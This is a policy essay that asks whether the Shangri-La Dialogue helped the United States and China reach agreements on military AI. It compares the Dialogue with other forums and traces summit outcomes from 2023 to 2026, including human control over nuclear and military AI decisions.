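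These writers disagree about whether Beijing feels strong or exposed, but most think the problem is putting a minister on a public stage. None blames a refusal to talk to the American military or anything related to AI. Dong had met Hegseth in Beijing that same month. Beijing may therefore still agree to a private meeting on military AI when it will not send a minister to appear publicly in Singapore.

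The absence may also end. In 2014 a Chinese general, Wang Guanzhong, departed from his script to complain about an atmosphere "suffused with hegemonism". China then sent low-level delegations until Wei's visit in 2019, according to The Strategist. But another five-year gap would be long for diplomacy on AI.

Ho and Hou both think China lost influence over the audience by staying away, though they disagree about how much. Ho regrets that Beijing missed a chance to promote its account of regional security and to answer Japan. A scholar told Hou that a forceful speech on the Iran war by China's minister, Dong, would have turned the audience against Washington. Neither Ho nor Hou names a negotiation that stalled because Dong was absent, which gives some support to critics who call the event a performance.

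### Hegseth's objection to conferences

The American delegation had a senior leader in 2026, but Hegseth told the delegates, "We don't need more conferences. We need more combat power," and then called for less Shangri-La and more ships and submarines. New Zealand's defence minister, Chris Penk, replied that a country could have both. Australia's, Richard Marles, said that smaller states have "agency" when rules apply and warned that no state in the room would be well served if rules gave way to power. Hou took the replies as a sign that two of Washington's closest partners were losing patience with its rhetoric. The two ministers were defending rules and diplomacy in general, though, not talks on AI.

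In the same speech, Hegseth made the usual case for risk reduction, saying that the United States was meeting its Chinese counterparts more often and describing open lines between the two armed forces as "a practical guardrail" against miscalculation. He also said that weekend that he wished Dong had come, because the two sides often perceive actions at sea and in the air differently. He criticized conferences but seems to have had no objection to direct talks with China.

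Reporters at the South China Morning Post had expected Hegseth to bring up AI rivalry, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *Shangri-La Dialogue*, but the transcript does not mention AI. He did address new military technology that day, when he, Marles and Britain's defence secretary announced a joint project to build unmanned undersea vehicles for protecting cables.

For diplomacy on military AI, Hegseth's omission of the subject was more damaging than Dong's absence, because even if a Chinese minister had attended, he would have had no American position on AI to respond to. Meng spoke about human control and legal limits but could not commit his government to either. Hegseth could have said what the United States would accept, but he did not raise the subject.

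### Beijing's own forum

The Xiangshan Forum, held in Beijing each autumn, is "considered China's answer" to the Singapore meeting, according to AFP. China's defence ministry expected nearly 100 official delegations at the forum's twentieth anniversary in September 2026, with more than 60 officials ranked minister, chief of staff or higher, according to China Daily's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026). That is about twice as many delegations as the Dialogue attracts.

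Ministers also use the Beijing forum for public posturing. AFP's *China defence minister slams 'hegemonic logic' at Beijing forum* (2025) reports that Dong denounced "acts of bullying" in a speech full of thinly veiled references to the United States. Beijing evidently accepts public criticism when its own minister is making it, despite objecting to it from others.

The Xiangshan Forum does cover AI and include American experts. *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026) lists military technology among the subjects of that year's four plenary and eight parallel sessions. Cui shared a stage there with David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. In *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum* (2026), Francesca Giovannini, who runs a Harvard project on nuclear weapons, called for a rethink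 of arms control. Inspectors can't count AI the way they count warheads and missiles. The "behavioral" arms control of the title would presumably set rules for what states do with a technology rather than how much of it they own.

American interest in the Xiangshan Forum may be rising. Global Times' *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes observers who said that the US delegation was "at a higher level than last year". But Xiangshan is an odd alternative to a forum that looks partisan. IISS may lean towards Western views, as Beijing suspects, but China hosts Xiangshan and is itself one of the two rivals.

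### Too broad for a technical subject

Tan, a researcher at RSIS, accepts that security conferences are "invaluable for risk reduction and norm formation". He thinks they let governments exchange views, clarify their policies and talk informally, even if they don't change the world. He also rejects Hegseth's contrast between conferences and combat power, at least for digital threats. Digital tools are cheap, work against both civilian and military targets, and blur the line between what the armed forces and other agencies each protect, so a state could buy many weapons and remain insecure.

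Tan says the difficulty is that governments can't agree on what the threats are. UN groups have worked on the security of information technology since 1998 and have produced norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, but states still disagree about newer dangers such as AI, cybercrime, threats to undersea infrastructure and disinformation. Defence officials can still make progress without full agreement by working out where their interests overlap and which practices they find acceptable, but they need focused conversations to do this. Tan finds the Dialogue's topics too broad and prefers the Digital Defence Symposium, a yearly meeting in Singapore on cyber and information threats.

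Podcast interviews about the Dialogue from CSIS, a Washington think tank, give this complaint some support. *Takeaways from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024) and *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025) both feature IISS staff, one of whom helps organise the event. The summary of the 2025 interview lists cross-regional security, hybrid threats and uncertainty about the international order as prominent themes. Neither interview's summary mentions AI, even though the 2024 Dialogue had a session with AI in its title. The summary of CSIS's *Summit Outcomes with Prashanth Parameswaran*, another podcast covering the 2025 Dialogue, mentions AI only as an investment in South-East Asian countries.

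Tan's employer, RSIS, co-organises the symposium with a cybersecurity centre that ASEAN's defence ministers set up in 2021, so he is recommending his own institution's event. The symposium does have advantages. MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026) records more than 300 participants from 35 countries at the fourth symposium in July 2026 and names China and the United States among its partner nations. The keynote speaker ran Britain's cyber and specialist operations command. People in such jobs are more likely than a defence minister to know how an AI system fails.

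But the symposium is not a forum on military AI either. According to RSIS's *The 3rd Digital Defence Symposium* (2025), that year's panels and working groups covered digital forces, responsible behaviour online, partnerships with companies, cyber resilience, disinformation and sharing threat information. None was devoted to AI that chooses targets or helps run nuclear forces. The Dialogue has offered a more focused session on military AI than the symposium has.

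AI was more prominent in 2026, at least in the official dinner speech by Joseph Leong, the top civil servant in Singapore's defence ministry (Leong, 2026, *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*). He said AI agents had brought "synthetic actors" into military operations and warned that AI shortens the time for decisions. He insisted that people and institutions must stay responsible for what machines do, and that the symposium "must not just be a talk-shop". But his plans for 2027 were about cyber security. Singapore would help ASEAN's defence ministries put 11 existing UN norms into practice and host a regional cyber exercise.

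Leong also said that senior officials and commanders have to settle who is accountable for an AI system and can't delegate that to IT teams. A technical meeting can work out how an officer should check a machine's advice, but somebody more senior has to order the armed forces to do it. It seems possible to combine the two kinds of meeting, since officials prepared GUIDE, a narrow text, before the Dialogue and ministers launched it there.

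Another problem with Tan's proposal is that he expects rules to develop among "like-minded partners". That may work for South-East Asian states that want to protect their networks from the same criminals. But the most dangerous misreading of a military AI system would occur between the United States and China, and a more precise agenda would not make them like-minded.

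## Where the United States and China have reached results on military AI

Since 2023, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a few points about AI and weapons, all through meetings between their presidents rather than at the Dialogue. Their one clear success in Singapore, a 2024 meeting of defence ministers, dealt with military communication in general.

The last column of this table shows which of the four kinds each result was, from public discussion up to a commitment, and whether it was about AI.

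| When | Where | Who met | AI on the agenda? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Dialogue | Austin and Li, for a handshake | No | None |
| November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Biden and Xi | Yes | Standing channel between armed forces, not about AI; agreement to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | Yes | Contact |
| May 2024 | The Dialogue | Austin and Dong | No | Contact and plans for a standing channel, not about AI |
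| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Yes | Commitment on nuclear weapons |
| May–June 2025 | The Dialogue | No Chinese minister | In public speeches | Public discussion |
| Autumn 2025 | Malaysia | Hegseth and Dong | Not in press reports | Agreement on standing channels, not about AI |
| Mid-May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Yes | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| Late May 2026 | The Dialogue | No Chinese minister | Raised in public by Meng, not by Hegseth | Public discussion |
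| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Yes | Agreement on a standing channel, military use unclear |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Yes | Commitment, by the American account |

### Austin and Dong in Singapore, 2024

China cut off most defence contacts in August 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, the Pentagon complained that Beijing had since "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level talks. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore contact. Carnegie welcomed the agreement but noted that their countries' military talks had a long history of stopping and starting. It expected the restored links to remove only a small part of the risk in the Western Pacific.

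When defence ministers Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun first met in person on 31 May 2024, their presidents had already decided that the two armed forces should talk. According to the Pentagon's official summary, Austin said that theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region, would resume telephone calls in the coming months. He also welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communication by the end of the year, and objected to recent Chinese military activity around Taiwan. China's spokesman called the talks constructive.

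IISS claimed in that year's proceedings that the meeting would have an appreciable effect. Events supported this claim for a few months. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command. But in November, Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos, after another American arms sale to Taiwan. Although the ministers had reopened a channel in Singapore, Beijing could still cut off contact at their level whenever it was angry.

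The two men did not discuss military AI, according to Amber Wang's South China Morning Post report from that June, *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules*. Some observers told Wang that Taiwan and the South China Sea may have been more pressing. The Dialogue did hold a special session on AI the next day.

In Singapore, a senior Chinese officer did raise the issue with a newspaper. Speaking anonymously, he told Wang that the United States was putting AI into weapons as fast and as widely as it could. He asked what would happen if it used AI in nuclear weapon systems, and said this "should attract the attention of the world". His minister apparently did not raise that question with Austin.

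### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi discussed AI and nuclear weapons at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide* quotes the White House as saying that both men wanted to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 90-minute meeting followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

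This is the firmest result in the table, since both presidents endorsed it and the wording is public, but it is narrow. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He presented human control as a simple place to start.

John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the Lima statement encouraging but non-binding. Shanahan is a retired American general, not the acting defence secretary who spoke at the 2019 Dialogue. He thinks a ban on automated launch covers the best-understood danger, but he worries more about AI in the sensors, intelligence reports and ordinary military networks that shape what leaders believe is happening. An error could pass from one system to the next,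 and leaders might not know that AI had influenced the information they were given. A president could personally order a launch because of such an error without violating the statement.

Shanahan also records that an early draft of the American declaration on military AI, which General Haugh promoted at the 2024 Dialogue, included a call for governments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States and China, talking privately, therefore published a principle that had been dropped from a text meant for dozens of countries. This gives some support to critics who think a large gathering is the wrong place for this subject, though the two governments may have found the principle easier to accept because they had no plans to break it.

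### Three summits in 2026

Trump took office two months after the Lima meeting, and AI returned to the two presidents' agenda when he visited Beijing in May 2026. CNAS had urged him to raise the military uses of AI, arguing that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new weapons. Wang (2026) warned in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two countries might struggle to reach a consensus.

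Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's spokesman mentioned development and better governance but not armed forces. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford University forum DigiChina, specialists saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

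Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a set of practical wins, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may help in a communiqué, but it would be dangerous in an agreement about what a warning system may do.

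The promised talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described them as the countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) more accurately called them the first under Trump's administration, since Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement.

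Economic officials seem to have been in charge this time. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents in the days before the summit, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

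The summit then produced two results on AI: a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments' published texts nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them side by side, and the main differences are that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

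Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If the software on a Chinese drone mistook an American destroyer for a target, it is unclear from the published wording whether an officer, a diplomat or a Treasury official would respond, if anyone did. The channel is an improvement on public discussion, but it may turn out to be for cyberattacks and runaway commercial systems.

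China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the eight results, then says separately that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It doesn't link the memorandum to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. In that report, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, read the emphasis on working-level and military contact as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal diplomacy.

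Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement varies across his remarks, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said "any military decisions", which would include a program's choice of a single target. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, a human could approve an offensive and leave thousands of smaller choices to machines.

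Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That is compatible with what Bessent said, but it refers to AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

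On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, although it was a suitable place to restate the principle that Xi had accepted in Lima. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

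Shenzhen therefore counts as a commitment only if one accepts Bessent's account. It goes further than Lima because it would cover conventional weapons, but it is much easier to deny. A better test will come when officials try to write it down. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion on 23 November on how the two governments were advancing the dialogue and the incident channel, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

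### Unofficial talks, REAIM and the United Nations

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Their talks are older than any official channel on the subject. Experts can try out definitions and proposals that their governments are not ready to endorse, and the talks can continue when ministers refuse to meet. But the participants can't commit their governments to anything, and the Tsinghua centre's June 2026 report builds on the agreement that Trump and Xi had reached the month before. Shanahan recommends using unofficial and official talks together on AI and nuclear weapons, which seems right.

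REAIM, the series of summits on responsible military AI, produces texts for governments to endorse, but support from the United States and China has declined. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next text, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither joined the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. China still sent a delegation, whose leader explained Beijing's idea of "human-centered" military AI.

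REAIM summits have a narrower agenda than the Shangri-La Dialogue and end with a written text, two of the features critics find missing from the Dialogue. The United States and China both stopped signing anyway, so a better-designed meeting evidently can't make up for governments' unwillingness to sign.

At the United Nations, the difficulty has been getting many governments to agree on any rules. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. Geiss thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. He suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United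 States and China to discuss it with each other. Zhou Bo, the retired colonel who joined China's 2026 delegation in Singapore, told the same audience that the two countries should lead in making rules and not wait for Europe.

On 21 November 2026, governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft them, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. The agreement falls well short of the treaty by the end of 2026 that Spoljaric had called for at the Dialogue, but it is a mandate to write a text, which delegates in Singapore have never had.

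### Whether the Dialogue contributed

The Dialogue may have contributed to these agreements even though the table does not show it. Presidents announce what officials have prepared, and they rarely credit a conference. Officers who already know each other may also find it easier to discuss a sensitive new subject.

The renewal of military contact and the diplomacy behind the nuclear statement probably ran side by side, both with the presidents' approval. Austin and Dong met in Singapore in May 2024, commanders spoke in September and the presidents made their nuclear statement in Lima in November, so the first two could appear to have led to the third. But Biden and Xi had ordered the military contact restored six months before the Singapore meeting, and the year of diplomacy that CNAS describes must also have begun well before it. Dong then refused to see Austin within days of the Lima statement,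 which would be surprising if the statement had depended on good relations between the defence ministries.

The timing of events can also wrongly suggest that the Dialogue influenced a meeting between the two presidents. Since 2023 they have met every autumn around the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, so anything that happens at the Dialogue will come about half a year before one of their meetings.

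The case that the Dialogue contributed is even weaker for 2026. About two weeks before it opened, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and trade and Treasury officials handled what followed. Meng's appeal in Singapore for human control resembles what Bessent described in November. But Xi had accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and Chinese diplomats were promoting a wider version in A Coruña in February 2026, so Beijing and Washington did not need the Dialogue to learn of the idea.

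The most promising link between the Dialogue and a result is the planned military memorandum on crisis communication. Austin and Dong planned a working group on that subject in 2024, and the two armed forces agreed in September 2026 to conclude the memorandum. If its drafters built on the group's work, the Dialogue helped to start something that outlasted a change of president. The memorandum could matter for AI even if it doesn't mention AI, because officers need a way to ask the other side whether a threatening move was a software error.

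The attendance of China's defence minister has made less difference than one would expect from the arguments over his absence. Li came in 2023 but refused to meet Austin. Dong came in 2024 and held a useful meeting, but it did not cover AI. In the two years when no Chinese minister came, Dong and Hegseth met elsewhere. Samaa TV reported that they agreed on new military channels in autumn 2025, after talks in Malaysia and a telephone call. They met again in Beijing in May 2026. The most extensive agreements on AI were reached in 2026, when no Chinese minister attended the dialogue.

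If Dong's absence did any harm, it was most likely to delay an agreement. *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) cites a CSIS judgement from May 2025 that military communication had been "limited" since Trump's return. If Dong had come to Singapore that month, he and Hegseth might have agreed on their channels five months sooner. But the two countries were in the middle of a trade war, so they might just as easily have had only another handshake. The state of the relationship also affects who attends, and four years, with two American presidents and two Chinese ministers, are too few to separate its effect from that of attendance.

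Better evidence exists, mostly in government files. The most useful would be agendas for US–China military talks from the weeks just before and just after a Dialogue. If AI appeared only on the later agenda, that would be strong evidence that the Dialogue mattered. Drafts of the crisis memorandum would show whether it grew out of the 2024 working group. Full records of the Austin–Dong meeting, rather than the short readouts, could show whether AI came up under another heading, such as nuclear risk. IISS papers from its January planning meetings might show whether the United States or China ever asked for time to discuss AI.

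Negotiators could answer part of this question sooner. Sullivan knows who first proposed the Lima wording and what changed Beijing's mind, and Bessent knows where the idea for the incident channel came from. If either traced a change of position to a conversation in Singapore, that would be stronger evidence than the order of dates. If their Chinese counterparts gave the same account, it would be hard to dispute.
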